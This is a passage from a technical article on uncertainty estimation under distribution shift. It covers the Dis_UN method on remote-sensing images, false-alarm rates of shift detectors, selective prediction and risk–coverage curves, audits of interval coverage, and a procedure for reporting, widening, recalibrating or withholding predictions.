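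The harder test used pixels that do not show pure vegetation. One scene was a satellite image of Leipzig with 30-metre pixels, and the other was an aerial image of a lake and forest in the United States with 1-metre pixels. Cherif and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty separated vegetation from water, cloud, shadow and buildings:

| Method | Separation, satellite scene | Separation, aerial scene |
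|---|---|---|
| Dis_UN | 0.648 | 0.795 |
| Ensemble with predicted noise | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Ensemble of plain networks | 0.337 | 0.465 |
| Dropout | 0.212 | 0.328 |

The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for complete separation. It does not measure coverage, which would require reference trait values that these pixels lack.

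The average also ignores the direction of the difference. For leaf area, Dis_UN gave water, cloud and shadow *less* uncertainty than dense vegetation, yet the average counts this as successful separation. The reversal occurs because extra leaves barely change the light reflected by a canopy that is already dense. Dense canopies therefore have similar spectra but large errors, so the regression learned to associate small distances with large errors.

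Dis_UN can also understate the uncertainty. City pixels that include trees resemble the training data and get lower uncertainty values than water pixels. Cherif and colleagues suspect that it underestimates uncertainty for chlorophyll and carotenoids, because these pigments affect only a small part of the spectrum. The method measures the angle between spectra, which removes harmless differences in illumination. But the angle also stays the same when an instrument reads 20% too high in every band, so only the embedding distance could reveal that fault.

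### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when shifted inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are shifted, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 shifted inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{90}{90+495} \approx 15\%.$$

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. If two such detectors make independent errors, requiring both to agree raises the share of real alarms to 77% but catches only 81% of the shifted inputs. Detectors that use the same embedding are unlikely to make independent errors. If a fifth of the inputs were shifted, 82% of the original detector's alarms would be real. Users therefore need to estimate how common shifted inputs are before they can interpret an alarm.

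### Selective prediction

A system that can refuse needs a measure of what refusal achieves. In selective prediction, a model $f$ comes with a rule $g$ that equals 1 when the system answers and 0 when it refuses. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard quantities, for a loss $\ell$:

$$\phi = \Pr\{g(X)=1\}, \qquad R = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid g(X)=1\big].$$

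Researchers call $\phi$ "coverage", but "answer rate" avoids confusion with the coverage of an interval. $R$ is the selective risk, the average loss on the answered cases. The risk–coverage curve plots $R$ against $\phi$ as the threshold for answering changes.

As an example, suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 stars wrong. Ten of the errors are among its 500 most confident predictions, 30 among the next 300 and 60 among the last 200:

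| Answer rate | Error rate, model's confidence | Error rate, random refusal | Error rate, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 0% |

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, and by the risk when the model answers 80% and 90% of cases. On the materials data, refusing the cases with the highest detector scores closed only 14% to 37% of the gap between random refusal and a perfect ranking.

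The best threshold for withholding a prediction depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal, a result that *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces to Chow in 1970. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the system should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. This rule requires probabilities that are still calibrated after any shift.

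A shift can also make the ranking worse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that the curve moved further from the ideal as the images became more damaged. Similarly, abstention failed for Earth-observation models under heavy cloud.

A policy that never answers makes no errors, so a risk value means little without the answer rate. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assigns infinite risk to such a policy so that it doesn't count as a success.

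High refusal rates are sometimes correct. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, a weighted conformal method refused to predict an average of 98% of cases on five datasets whose test cases lay beyond the training range. The few predictions it made were not always reliable. For the strength of old concrete, it made predictions for about eight cases per run, and its 95% intervals contained only 67% of the true values.

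### Monitoring before and after labels arrive

The alarm rate over a batch can reveal a shift even when most individual alarms are false. The detector above raises alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points for a batch of 1,000. If 3% of the batch is shifted, the expected rate is 7.6%, nearly four standard errors higher. Operators can track the alarm rate separately for each modality, along with the pattern of missing data and the average interval width. Separate tracking helps because, as Mou and colleagues note, modalities can drift at different speeds or in opposite directions.

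No check on the inputs can detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers. In the engineering benchmark, an air-quality sensor was trained on data up to November and then used through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range. Yet the 95% intervals from a Gaussian process covered only 69–74% of true values in each month from December to March.

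A small audit can reveal this kind of failure. Suppose an operator obtains the true values for 50 randomly chosen predictions with 90% intervals, and treats ten or more misses as a warning. If coverage is 90%, the audit gives a false warning 2.5% of the time. It detects a fall to 70% coverage 96% of the time, but a fall to 80% only 56% of the time.

The audit sample must be drawn at random from the answered cases, because labeling only flagged cases would miss failures that raised no alarm. Labeling a few refused cases also shows whether the system refuses too often. Repeated audits need a stricter rule, because 52 weekly audits with a 2.5% false-alarm rate have a 73% chance of at least one false warning. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) offers an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often operators check it.

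### Report, widen, recalibrate or refuse

These checks can be combined into one procedure. Developers should set its thresholds before use, on test data that contain the expected shifts.

1. Check each modality separately for presence, quality and distance from the training data. Drop a faulty one and switch to the calibration for the remaining pattern. If that pattern has no calibration, **refuse**.
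2. Check whether the input lies within the range of the labelled data, and whether the prediction obeys the relevant physical laws. If either check fails and a closer look confirms it, **refuse**.
3. If a recent audit supports the stated coverage, both overall and for this kind of input, **report** the prediction.
4. If coverage is too low or unknown, look for a few hundred random labelled cases from the new population and **recalibrate** on them. Without labels, importance weights can replace them if the shift is a covariate shift and the effective sample size is large enough.
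5. If neither is possible, but an earlier test measured how much errors grow under the same kind of shift, **widen** the interval by that factor and mark it as provisional.
6. In all other cases, **refuse**, and state which measurement or label would allow an answer.

The closer look in step 2, which could be a repeat measurement or an expert's inspection, matters because most alarms may be false. For step 4, the engineering benchmark gives a rough guide to sample size. Under a mild shift, its weighted method refused at most 1% of cases on datasets with an effective sample size above 120, but 26% to 76% where it was 38 or less. Widening is the weakest repair because it corrects a bias inefficiently.

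For example, if a star's spectrum is unusable, step 1 removes the spectrum. The 90% interval for the star's age then widens from ±1.6 billion years to ±3.3 billion years, as in the earlier example of calibration by pattern. If the star is also fainter than any labelled star, step 2 leads to a refusal.

### What to tell the reader of a result

Someone who receives an interval cannot repeat these checks, so the result should come with a short statement of what the developers tested. For a model of stellar ages, with invented numbers, it might contain:

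| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Population tested | 2,400 randomly chosen stars from one survey, all observed with the same spectrograph |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% overall; 91% of 1,900 stars with a spectrum; 86% of 500 without; 84% of the faintest 240 |
| Typical interval width | 3.2 billion years with a spectrum, 6.6 billion without |
| Calibration set | 1,000 stars with a spectrum, 300 without |
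| Answer rate | 93% |
| Untested shifts | Other spectrographs, crowded fields, revised stellar models |

The engineering benchmark shows why overall coverage is not enough to decide when to withhold or flag a prediction. Under a mild shift, most methods' coverage was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in their worst subgroup than on average. Under a severe shift, a Gaussian process's intervals covered every case in a ship-turbine dataset, but they were twice as wide as the entire range of true values.

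The size of the calibration set should be measured in independent objects, not rows of data. When the benchmark's conformal methods used calibration rows from the same jet engines as the training rows, their intervals became 10–30% narrower, and coverage on new engines fell by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points.
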